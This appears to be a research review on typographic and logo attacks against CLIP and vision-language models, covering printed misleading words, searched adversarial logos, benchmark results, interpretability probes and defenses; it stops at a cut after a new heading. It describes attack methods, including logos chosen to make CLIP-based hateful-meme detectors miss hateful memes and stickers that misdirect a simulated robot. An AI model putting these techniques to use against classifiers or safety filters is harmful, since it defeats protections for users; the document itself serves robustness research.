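In 2021, researchers at OpenAI taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple and showed it to CLIP, their contrastive model. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, the model was more confident of its answer with the note than without it.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, then measured how often such labels made the intended wrong class CLIP's top answer. They printed a short text at eight fixed places on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. Across 1,000 photographs, "trash" produced "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time. The text changed only about 8% of the pixels.

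In an example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP gave "Chihuahua" 17.5% for a photograph of a chihuahua, with other small dogs close behind. With "pizza" printed over the dog, "pizza" received 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The margin of "Chihuahua" over "pizza", measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, fell from above +2.2 to ln(1.5 / 83.7), or −4.0. The value +2.2 is a lower bound because "pizza" was not among the nine leading answers for the original photograph, and the lowest of those had 1.9%.

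Text can cause a misclassification without naming the wrong class. Adding "Meow" changed CLIP's classification to Siamese cat for 46.5% of the photographs, and adding "$$$" changed it to piggy bank for 36.4%. OpenAI attributes this to neurons in CLIP's highest layers that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". It is impossible to tell from such a neuron's output alone whether it responded to the object or the writing.

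These tests use the same photographs without the text as a control, so they show that the text caused the wrong answer, but not at which layer it did so or whether CLIP still encoded the dog.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, tried to separate visual from written information in the output of CLIP's image encoder. They learned a projection matrix, a linear map that keeps some directions of that output and discards others. If such a map can suppress the word and restore recognition of the object, the output still contained information about the object, but the word had outweighed it. They also collected 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes, which later studies use as a test set.

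### How the word reaches the encoder's summary

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP's vision encoder that carry information about the written word in *Dyslexify*, presented at ICLR in 2026. The transformer versions of CLIP have a vector for each square of the picture and one extra summary vector, usually called the cls token, that stands for no particular part of it. The cls token gathers information from the squares by attention. Its final state becomes the vector that CLIP compares with the candidate texts, so a written word can change CLIP's answer only by changing this token.

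To find out at which layer information about the word reaches the summary token, the researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Because the printed name was always wrong, the object probe could not use it to identify the object.

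The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the encoder, improved abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model tested. Information about the object therefore builds up in the summary token before information about the word does, and the later information does not erase the earlier.

Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes, whereas the perceptrons tended to lower it. The researchers therefore concentrated on attention heads, the units that work side by side within an attention layer, each with its own pattern of attention. They scored every head by how much it attends to text. For one picture,

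share = attention from the summary token to squares with text / attention from the summary token to all squares

and a head's score is the sum of its shares over all pictures. Suppose a head keeps 30% of its attention on the summary token itself and spreads 70% over the squares, with 42% falling on text. Its share is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.6. The pictures for this step were 10,000 photographs with little text of their own, to which the researchers added text in the bottom two rows of squares.

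In ViT-B, the smallest encoder, most attention heads showed no bias toward the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. These were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after those layers.

The highest-scoring head seems to respond to text. It attended more to the squares when a picture contained added text, and more to the summary token otherwise. Some ordinary photographs also activated it, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

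### Removing the heads that carry the word

A high score shows where a head attends but does not prove that the head affects the answer, so Hufe and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. They set a head's contribution to the summary token to zero, left its contributions to the squares unchanged, and measured accuracy on pictures with and without added words. If this improved accuracy on the pictures with words, they added the head to the set for removal. They stopped when accuracy on the pictures without words had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had produced no improvement.

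The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 for the five encoders. The blurring column comes from a comparison in which a text detector found the added words and a filter blurred them before CLIP processed the picture.

| Encoder | Heads removed | Words added, intact encoder | Words added, heads removed | Words added, then blurred | Clean, intact encoder | Clean, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
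| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

The largest gain was 22.06 points, in ViT-G, which lost 0.66 points on clean pictures. That gain recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the added words. Blurring did better than removing the heads in every encoder, by almost 11 points in ViT-G, so the removed heads account for much of the word's influence but not all of it.

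A second intervention left the heads in place and changed only where they attend. The researchers fixed the share of attention that the selected heads keep on the summary token and scaled the rest to match. The written word became a less likely answer when the heads attended more to the summary token and less to the squares, and a more likely answer when they attended more to the squares. This ties the effect to the transfer of information from the squares to the summary token.

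Removing the heads also lowered the encoders' accuracy on a test of recognizing printed words by 8 to 30 points, which confirms that the heads are used for reading in general. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered encoders only where being misled by text is a greater risk than failing to read it. One of their examples is a CLIP-based model that classifies skin lesions. On one dataset, added labels cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

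For CLIP, these experiments nearly meet the full test for a late override. The model encodes the object earlier, its output names the word, and the word takes effect through heads in the second half of the vision encoder. The evidence for the first condition is incomplete. The object probe shows that the summary token encoded the object before information about the word reached it, but nobody computed a margin between the two answers at the middle layers.

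### A faster search, and the repaired encoder inside a VLM

Dyslexify needs labeled pictures and a new accuracy test for each head. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published a method in July 2026 that avoids both. They examine the last fifth of the encoder's layers. For each head there, they draw random directions in the space of the head's output and treat each one as a possible concept. For a given direction, they compute for every square

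attribution = a × (v − f)

where a is the attention the head pays to the square, v is the strength of the direction in what that square supplies, and f is its strength in the head's combined output. The attribution is high when the head attends to a square that carries more of the concept than the output as a whole does.

Heads become candidates for removal if their positive attributions fall mostly on squares with text. The default rule selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above the other heads in their layer. The whole search uses 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

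On three sets of photographs with misleading notes, the five encoders averaged 71.7%, 78.7% and 74.7% after this treatment. Dyslexify reached 67.0%, 67.6% and 70.1% when Liu and colleagues ran it on a similarly small sample. Its originally published averages, which used far more data, are closer at 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2%, and Dyslexify is still ahead on two of the three sets for ViT-L.

The method also reduced the share of ViT-H's answers that named the written word instead of the object, from 42.0% to 14.4% on one dataset. Higher accuracy alone would not show this reduction, because it could come from fewer errors of other kinds.

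Silencing selected heads helps much less inside a VLM. Liu and colleagues silenced them in the vision encoders of seven models and tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in three Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 and 1.7 points in two Gemma 3 models, and 0.2 points or less in two InternVL3.5 models. The same approach had added 8 to 36 points in CLIP.

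Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem. Their method keeps the word out of the summary token, but VLMs such as LLaVA also use the vectors for the individual squares, and the squares that cover the note still contain the writing. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by silencing the heads at all positions. They still had to guess which heads matter, because many VLM encoders have no summary token. They used the vector of the top-left square as a substitute.

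DeepStack is another possible explanation for the small gains in Qwen3-VL, because any features it takes from before the last fifth of the encoder bypass the silenced heads. The small gains could also mean that the repair was incomplete, or that in these models the written word overrides the object mainly in the language model.

### How often a label misleads a VLM

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of real photographs for testing this effect. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of objects, each object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. In a second version of each photograph, the researchers covered the writing with the note's own color. The two versions differ only in the word, so if a model's answer changes between them, the word is the likely cause.

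They first tested 99 contrastive models, which had to choose between the name of the object and the written word. Accuracy fell by 26 points on average. It fell more when the notes were larger or the encoder divided images into smaller squares, but model size made no noticeable difference. Accuracy also depended heavily on the training data. Versions of the ViT-B-16 design that the OpenCLIP project trained in the same way on different datasets scored from 68% to 92% on the labeled photographs, while OpenAI's original version scored only 40%.

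The VLMs received the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" with the object and the word as the two options.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, on its own | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
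| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Larger language models generally resisted typographic attacks better, though Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than LLaVA-1.6-34B. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made little difference.

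These photographs have become easy for some later models. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) report scores of 99.1% for GPT-4.1-mini but only 78.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. Attacks written for a particular picture still work. On a set where a VLM wrote the misleading text, GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 17.1%. Replacing that text with irrelevant words raised the scores to 76.7% and 63.7%, so the misleading text caused a large part of the errors.

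In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed seven commercial models one line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it and the instruction "Name the animal you see". Six of them, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered "dog" in all 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese trials. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "cat" in 12 of the 50 English trials and in none of the Chinese ones.

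The 50 trials repeat one picture, so they measure how consistent each model is but provide little evidence of how often labels mislead it in general. Zheng and colleagues note that the drawing contains little visual detail and that a photograph might have helped some models resist the label. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They report no result for the same drawing without the word, so it is unclear whether all seven models would have recognized the cat.

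Misread labels can also cause physical errors. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that relies on CLIP to identify objects. They placed stickers around the rooms, each with the name of the object the robot was looking for. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. The robot's original object detector does not respond to writing. The researchers added CLIP to represent systems that rely on it.

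### Whether the word wins before the language model begins

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that VLMs inherit the weakness from their vision encoders. Even if they do, the figures suggest that LLaVA's encoder still passes information about the object to the language model. All the LLaVA models they tested use the same CLIP encoder, which on its own chose the object in 33.9% of the labeled photographs, while LLaVA-1.6-34B chose it in 84.9%. So in at least 51% of the photographs, the VLM chose the object even though the encoder's summary favored the word.

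In those cases, the squares presumably still contained information about the object, and the language model used it. But a model could also choose the other option without identifying the object, just by recognizing that the writing is a trick. Asking an open question, or adding a third option that names an object not in the image, would rule out that explanation.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a LLaVA model with a different encoder that had scored 74.8% on the labeled photographs. The resulting model was not clearly more resistant to the labels, and its overall performance was worse. This preliminary experiment tested only one replacement encoder, so it is not conclusive, but it does not support the idea that the encoder's summary determines the VLM's answer.

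Prompts provide another kind of evidence. The vision encoder never receives the prompt, so if changing only the prompt corrects an answer, the encoder's output must already have contained the information needed for it. Lu and colleagues tried a two-step prompt that asks the model to look for suspicious text before it answers. On the SCAM photographs of real notes, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.4%, and on versions with digitally added words it rose from 67.6% to 91.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-8B's accuracy on the real notes, however, fell from 92.9% to 86.9%. Here too, a model may be choosing its answer by elimination.

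Lu and colleagues also examined which properties of the text reduce accuracy. On 600 pictures with misleading text, two VLMs averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 88.9% on the clean originals. Blurring the text slightly, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy to 64.6%. Removing its meaning, for example by substituting random letters or a vague word such as "object", raised it to 86.6%. On the scale used for patching scores, the changes in appearance undid 24% of the text's effect, and the changes in meaning undid 93%.

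In a further comparison, text irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not it matched the picture. This fits better with a language model that receives both the object and the word, and gives weight to the word when it looks like an answer. If the writing simply displaced the object from the encoder's vectors, an irrelevant word of similar size should have done similar harm.

None of these experiments measured a margin inside the language model on a labeled photograph. For VLMs, the evidence therefore shows that the written word causes the model to name that word in its output. Information about the object probably also survives the encoder in many cases. The layer at which the word overrides the object is unknown. In deletion experiments, Steinberg and Gal found that information about written words is most vulnerable at very different depths in different models, so a result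 for one model would not carry over to another.

Westerhoff and colleagues point out that the SCAM photographs are well suited to filling this gap because each has a matching version without the word. The note also lies beside the object, so the two mostly occupy different image tokens. For example, a clock with a note reading "taxi" might have a margin for "clock" of −3.0 with the word visible and +4.0 with it covered. A researcher could copy only the clock's image tokens from the covered version into the labeled run, before the first layer of the language model. If the margin stays near −3.0, the clock's tokens were intact and the word acted through other tokens. If it rises to +2.0, the encoder had already mixed the word into the clock's tokens.

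Copying the note's tokens instead shows how much the language model takes directly from the writing. The researcher would also need to copy the background tokens, since vision encoders sometimes store information about the whole picture there. The researcher would then patch the answer position layer by layer to show that the change happens late.

### When reading the label is the right answer

Many of these answers are arguably not recognition errors, because people write on things to identify them. The word SUGAR on an opaque jar is the best available evidence of its contents, and a model that ignored it would be less useful. CLIP's training also rewarded reading, since the captions it learned from often repeat words that appear in the picture.

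The question may also allow the written word as an answer. CLIP had to pick one class for the apple, and "an apple with a note saying iPod" was not on the list. The word over the drawing of the cat could be read as a caption, and a model that answers "dog" may have interpreted the drawing as a poor picture of a dog.

This reply works better for some tests than for others. The SCAM question is about the entity depicted in the photograph, and a note beside a clock does not make that entity a taxi. If the model's answers had merely reflected a reasonable reading of the question, the explicit warning about typographic attacks should have changed them, but it hardly affected the results.

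Defenses against misleading text can also make a model worse at answering questions that require reading. Lu and colleagues protect a VLM by creating two versions of the image, each with the suspicious text replaced by a different irrelevant word. They accept the new answer only if the model gives it for both versions, and otherwise keep the original answer. With this safeguard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its performance on questions that require reading, compared with 40.5% when the text was replaced only once and there was no check for agreement.

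An experiment on late override therefore needs a question with one right answer, such as "Which object is next to the note?" rather than "What is this?" A second question about what the note says would test whether the model can distinguish the object from the text.

The ambiguity is greatest when a label with one person's name is on another person's face, because name badges and the backs of sports shirts normally name the wearer. There appear to be no published tests of this case. SCAM contains no personal data, and the other photo sets described here also consist of labeled objects. Commercial models often decline to identify people from their faces, which makes the experiment harder to run on them.

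CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to both the figure and related writing, which gives some reason to expect a badge to have an effect. But the findings on objects do not necessarily apply to people, and Cohen and colleagues' celebrity swaps do not establish the effect of a badge either, because a badge leaves the face in view.

A useful test would show a model the same celebrity wearing a blank badge, a badge with the right name, or a badge with another person's name, and ask whose face it is. A probe trained on faces without text could then show whether the model still encodes who the person is when it answers with the name on the badge.

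## A logo on an object

A logo can change a model's answer even when it contains no letters. The note on OpenAI's apple spelled out the wrong answer, but a wordless logo can affect the model only through its colors and shapes, or through a name the model has learned to associate with them. Many logos also contain words, and in those cases the writing and the association may jointly influence the answer.

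Most experiments on logos record only the model's answers. The main attempt to find a cause inside a VLM points to the projector, which comes before the language model's first layer.

### Logos that lead to an unrelated class

Researchers had already found by hand that a watermark of Chinese characters led image classifiers, including CLIP, to label pictures as cartons. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) automated most of the search for such cases. They began with CC12M, 12 million captioned web images, many of which show only a logo. They used CLIP to score every image against phrases describing logos and kept the top 1%, about 87,000 images. In a sample of 200, about 2% were not logos.

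To find logos that mislead a model toward a chosen class, such as "traffic light", they pasted each logo into the top left corner of a set of photographs and computed

score = photographs classified as "traffic light" / all photographs

They kept the 50 logos with the highest scores and removed by hand any that really showed a traffic light.

One logo that misled CLIP belongs to a migrant education organization and contains red, green and blue. With this logo in the corner of a photograph of a parking meter, CLIP classified the image as a traffic light. The organization has nothing to do with traffic, so CLIP apparently responded to the logo's colored shapes. The search for "iPod" repeatedly returned Apple's logo, which suggests that CLIP learned a link between the company and its product. Only the iPod case resembles a conflict between brands, because the wrong answer depends on whose logo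 it is.

The effects grew as the researchers added up to four logos, one in each corner. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell, and its precision for the target class (the share of "traffic light" answers that were right) came close to zero in some tests. They also tested three CLIP-based hateful-meme detectors by adding logos that CLIP associates with "harmless" to the memes. Two detectors fell almost to 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, and missed nearly all the hateful memes.

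In another test, CLIP had to choose between opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous", for photographs of faces. The share of negative answers approached 100% with enough logos. The Adidas logo was among those that led CLIP to choose "greedy".

Logos drawn at random from the same collection made little difference in any of these tasks, so the errors probably did not arise just because something covered a corner of the picture. The large effects are worst cases, because the researchers had selected those logos from 87,000 candidates for their ability to mislead. An ordinary logo on a product may not have a comparable effect.

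Using an object detector to mask the logos restored part of the lost accuracy, as did averaging CLIP's scores over ten crops of the picture. Cropping generally worked better for objects, but masking worked better for memes because cropping also cut away words needed for detection.

Logos that misled LLaVA's vision encoder also made LLaVA itself choose negative adjectives more often. Qraitem and colleagues conclude that the language model does not fully correct the encoder's error. This is plausible, since they chose the logos only for their effect on the encoder. But LLaVA could also give these answers if the encoder just passed on a recognizable logo and the language model had similar associations with it.

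### Graphics with and without words

The same research group later compared the effects of graphics and writing in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025). They sorted about 87,000 items from CC12M into text, graphics with words and graphics without words. They removed text that exactly matched a class name, because using it would have been an ordinary typographic attack.

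The remaining text was often very close to a class name. "J^P^N" led models to predict "Japan", and "senors" led them to predict "senior". These examples are nearly the same as typographic attacks that use a misspelled word. The wordless graphics are more informative about logos. Red-and-white designs resembling the Japanese flag led models to predict "Japan", brown logos and animal symbols led to "brown hair", and medical symbols led to "senior".

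The researchers pasted each item, at a tenth of the picture's size, in random places on pictures from classes other than the target. They ranked the items by how often the model switched to the target class, then looked for the best position for the strongest ones. The top edge worked best, especially its middle. Ten pictures per class were enough to find effective items.

An added graphic can also cause an error by hiding part of the object. To exclude such cases, the researchers masked the same area in each picture and counted only pictures that the model still classified correctly:

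success rate = pictures that switch to the target class / pictures still classified correctly with the area masked

They tested the models on recognizing gender, age, smiles, aircraft models and countries. Some attacks succeeded in up to 90% of cases. Text worked best, followed by graphics with words and then graphics without them. Combining text with a graphic raised the success rate to nearly 100% in some tests.

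OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model. LLaVA was somewhat more resistant, as was SigLIP, a contrastive model with a different training objective from CLIP's. Larger vision encoders were more vulnerable to text, which may be because they read it better. Training on a more carefully filtered dataset helped only slightly.

Items found with one model stayed up to 90% effective on another, and they lost the most effectiveness when the second model was SigLIP. The models probably learned similar associations from similar web data. Transfer provides no evidence about which layers hold these associations, because two models could share them in either early or late layers.

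As a defense, the researchers mentioned the added item in the prompt. For CLIP, they added a description of it to the candidate texts, so that a choice might read "a photo of a dog with a red circular logo". They asked LLaVA to describe any text or graphics as part of its response. The defense reduced the attacks' success rate by up to 15% and helped least against graphics without words.

This small improvement is evidence that the encoder can preserve information about an object despite the logo. As with the prompts tested on labeled photographs, new wording can correct an answer only if the encoder's vector still holds enough of that information. In the corrected cases, the logo had outweighed the information without erasing it. The experiment doesn't show whether the information also survived in the many attacks that still succeeded.

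### Brand names read into wordless logos

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, studied a different error. When asked to report the text visible in a logo, models often gave a brand name even though the logo contained no text. Shown McDonald's golden arches without lettering, for example, models reported the word "McDonald's".

The table shows how often four models avoided this error. For logos made only of words, the score is the share of logos the model read exactly. For the other two types, it is the share for which the model did not invent text.

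| Model | Symbol only | Symbol with words | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.3% | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44.4% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 33.9% | 80.1% | 99.5% |

The models invented text for 53% to 66% of the wordless symbols. Telling them to extract only text they could visually read did not solve the problem. On 60 logos with ornate or cursive lettering, they scored from 87% to 98%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models guessed some of these names from the overall design, because the models gave clean brand names even where the lettering was hard to read.

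A logo's color made almost no difference. Round logos produced slightly more invented names than irregular ones, perhaps because many famous car emblems are round.

The researchers also distorted the logos in nine ways: blurring, sharpening, two mirror flips, three kinds of rotation, inverted colors, and black rectangles over parts of the logo. On logos with text, o3, Gemini and Qwen3-VL scored about 97% to 99% under every distortion except the rectangles, and LLaVA scored about 91%. With the rectangles, which can hide letters, scores fell to between 51% and 59%. Li and colleagues conclude that no distortion reliably prevents invented names, but their scores for each distortion come from logos with text and so support that conclusion only indirectly.

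To look for a cause, the researchers turned to LLaVA-1.6-13B, whose internal activations are accessible. For each wordless logo, they averaged the image tokens that leave the projector:

z̄ = (z₁ + … + z_N) / N

They then trained a linear probe to predict from this average whether the model would invent text:

p(invented text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · z̄ + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of the vector. A penalty on large weights pushed most weights toward zero, so the probe relied on a small number of entries. The researchers took the 32 entries with the largest weights and set those entries to zero in every image token before the language model received it.

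The ablation reduced the rate of invented text by 29.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on logos made of words by only 3.2 points. Removing 32 random entries changed each rate by less than one point. If the error rate before the ablation was 66%, as in the main test, the ablation prevented a little under half of the errors.

Given this result, we can't assume that logo effects arise late. Even if a logit lens first shows "McDonald's" at layer 24 of the language model, the image tokens may already have pointed toward the name when they entered layer 1.

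The ablation shows that the signal behind the invented names depends heavily on a few entries that matter little for reading. It does not show that the projector creates the association. All visual information in LLaVA passes through the projector, so removing some of it there would also prevent an effect produced in a late layer. The vision encoder could equally have formed the association already.

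The study tested only reading, so we don't know whether LLaVA could still recognize the brands after the ablation. If it couldn't, the drop in invented text would reflect lost recognition. Some entries in these vectors can also be much larger than others, so a fairer random control would remove entries similar in size to the ablated ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not a full causal proof.

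This error is also not a late override, because the arches do identify McDonald's and the picture shows no other object for the logo to displace. The study shows where a logo's influence may enter a VLM, but the model could still process a conflict between a logo and an object differently.

### Altered logos and the objects around them

An object can also make a model overlook what its logo looks like. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands and asked models to count each logo's parts. An Adidas shoe might have four stripes instead of three, or an Audi five rings instead of four. The image generators also had trouble with these changes, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew four rings when the researchers asked for five.

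The questions avoided brand names and used neutral descriptions, such as "stylized curves" for the Nike swoosh. The models had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they almost always failed on the altered logos.

| Model | Shoe logos | Car logos | All altered logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.2% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
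| GPT-4.1 | 25.4% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 21.0% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| o4-mini | 27.5% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Average | 17.57% | 0.44% | 6.13% |

Newer models from 2025 did not do much better. GPT-5 scored 15.0% on the altered logos and Grok-4 scored 7.8%. Molmo-7B-D, a small open model trained to point at objects and count them, scored higher than both, at 19.6%. Giving o4-mini tools for zooming and cropping raised its score from 9.3% to 15.6%. All these models are now more than a year old, and there appear to be no published altered-logo scores for the leading models of late 2026.

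Vo and colleagues argue that the models recognize a familiar product and answer from memory instead of inspecting the emblem. The low scores for cars fit this account, but a simpler explanation is that the emblem takes up very little of the picture. The researchers varied the resolution of the pictures and found little effect. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because enlarging the whole picture leaves the emblem's share of it unchanged.

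Removing the background provides better evidence. It raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% across the benchmark's seven kinds of pictures, which also include animals, flags and game boards. The share of answers that matched the familiar but wrong number fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. In one logo example, o4-mini correctly counted four stripes when they appeared alone on plain white.

The surroundings therefore account for much of the bias, but accuracy rose only half as much as the rate of familiar wrong answers fell. Many of the remaining errors were other wrong numbers, so the models also have difficulty counting. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above the shoe, reduced average accuracy across the benchmark by another 4.5 points. Telling the models not to rely on prior knowledge raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points.

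In this report's terms, an altered logo is a knowledge conflict. If an Adidas logo has a fourth stripe, that stripe is the identity signal, and the competing answer, "three", comes from what the model learned about Adidas. The first part of the test for a late override requires evidence that some layer encoded the fourth stripe. Vo and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence using pictures of animals with four or five legs, but not logos.

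Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small VLM with a half-billion-parameter language model. The probes distinguished four legs from five with 95.3% accuracy at the end of the vision encoder, 91.2% after the projector and 89.1% at the last layer of the language model. The VLM's answers were only 49.7% accurate, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrides correct visual evidence with memorized knowledge.

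The control task weakens that conclusion. When the pictures showed four or five plain rectangles, the probe reached 100% accuracy at the last layer, but only 65.5% of the model's answers were correct. A group of rectangles has no usual number, so the model often failed to use the count even when no remembered number conflicted with it. The probes also averaged the vectors across token positions, so they show that the count was still present somewhere in the last layer, but not necessarily at the answer position.

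The leg experiment and the projector ablation concern different errors in different models, so the different depths they seem to suggest are not directly comparable. The model in the leg experiment ignores a detail of a familiar thing, while the one in the projector ablation reports a familiar name as printed text. Neither result predicts the layer at which one brand's badge would override recognition of another brand's product.

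### A product with another brand's badge

The most direct test would be to show the model a car, shoe or other product with a rival's badge on it. No published study appears to both do this and trace the answer layer by layer. The closest experiment removes the badge without replacing it.

Malarz, Manjak and colleagues (2025), in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, wanted to measure how well image generators can avoid reproducing brands. They removed the badges from 99 generated pictures of BMW cars and asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to choose among 12 brands and "no brand". The model still identified all 99 as BMWs. The grille and body shape were evidently enough, at least in these pictures, although the prompt told the model to consider such features.

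The same model named a brand in about 21% of 1,200 generated pictures that had none. LLaVA-1.5-13B did so in 33% with the best prompt and in 54% on average over four prompts. A tendency to name brands could inflate the BMW result, but the model would still have had to pick BMW over Mercedes and Audi every time. The BMW experiment provides the "object alone" control for a badge swap. Because the model can answer "BMW" from the car's body alone, an Audi badge on that body would create a real conflict.

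A full test would need several versions of each picture.

| Picture | What it would test |
|---|---|
| BMW with its badge removed | Whether the body alone is enough to identify the brand |
| Audi badge alone on a plain background | Whether the model recognizes the badge |
| Audi badge on a generic car | How strongly the badge acts when no other brand competes |
| BMW with an Audi badge | Which brand wins in a conflict |
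| BMW with a scrambled Audi badge | Whether any unfamiliar patch would have the same effect |
| Audi with a BMW badge | Whether the model simply prefers the name "Audi" |

The scrambled badge should keep the colors and size of the real one but break up its design. It can then show whether colors alone have an effect, as they may have for "traffic light" in *SLANT*. Suppose the margin of "BMW" over "Audi" is +4.0 without a badge, +3.5 with the scrambled badge and −2.0 with the real one. Adding a strange patch accounts for 0.5 of the drop, and the recognizable design for the other 5.5.

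Using every combination of body and badge allows a researcher to compare their strengths. In an invented example, the final margins of "BMW" over "Audi" are as follows:

| Body | BMW badge | Audi badge |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| Audi | +1.0 | −7.0 |

Changing the badge from Audi to BMW raises the margin by 8.0 on either body, while changing the body raises it by only 5.0 with either badge, so the badge is the stronger cue. A general preference for one name cannot explain the result, because each comparison uses both brands.

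Repeating this calculation at each layer would show how the balance between body and badge changes. Suppose the body contributes 5.0 and the badge 2.0 at layer 16 of 32, but the badge contributes 8.0 at the output. The badge has then overtaken the body in the second half of the language model, as must happen in a late override. These layer readings would need support from probes and patching.

The badge's size and position should vary too. LLaVA-1.5-7B divides a picture into a grid of 24 by 24 image tokens, so a badge 4% as wide as the picture is about one token wide. If a badge that small has no effect, the model may not have recognized it. Moving a larger badge from the hood to a wall behind the car would test whether the model connects the badge with the car. If it has the same effect on the wall, the model is probably responding to the brand wherever it appears in the picture.

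The pictures with the real and the scrambled badge make a good pair for patching because they differ only in one small area. The choice of token positions also matters. In experiments on conflicts between pictures and stored knowledge, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, while patching all positions changed 60% to 84% of them. A researcher who patched only the last token at one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the badge had no effect at that layer.

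Patching every position at once would not locate the badge's effect either, because in a model like LLaVA, if both runs use the same prompt, replacing the whole residual stream at one layer makes the remaining layers repeat the other run. The researcher should instead patch the badge's image tokens, the car's other image tokens, the words of the question and the answer position separately, as in the proposed test with the clock and its note.

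The patches should also run in both directions, as in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which measures the share of pictures whose top answer changes. Copying states from the scrambled-badge run into the real-badge run tests whether the badge's information is necessary for the answer "Audi", and copying them the other way tests whether that information is sufficient.

The same experiment should include the projector ablation. The researcher could find the entries that predict "Audi" from the badge alone and remove them in the conflict pictures. If the model then answers "BMW", the badge's influence depended on those entries, and evidence that the car is a BMW remained without them. In Qwen3-VL, the ablation would also have to cover the image features that DeepStack adds, because the badge could still affect the answer through them.

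As with written labels, the question needs one right answer. Manufacturers sell some cars under more than one brand, so "Which company's design is this car, whatever badge is on it?" is clearer than "What brand is this?"

Athletes are harder to test, because a sponsor's logo does not name a person. A Nike logo on LeBron James's shirt doesn't suggest another answer to "Who is this?" unless the model strongly associates the brand with another athlete. A better test would be to put a rival club's badge on a famous player's shirt and ask the model "Which player is this?" The margin would then be between the player's name and that of the rival club's best-known player. The controls would include the same player in a plain shirt and the rival club's shirt on someone the model doesn't recognize.

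## A news outlet's logo against the content of the article

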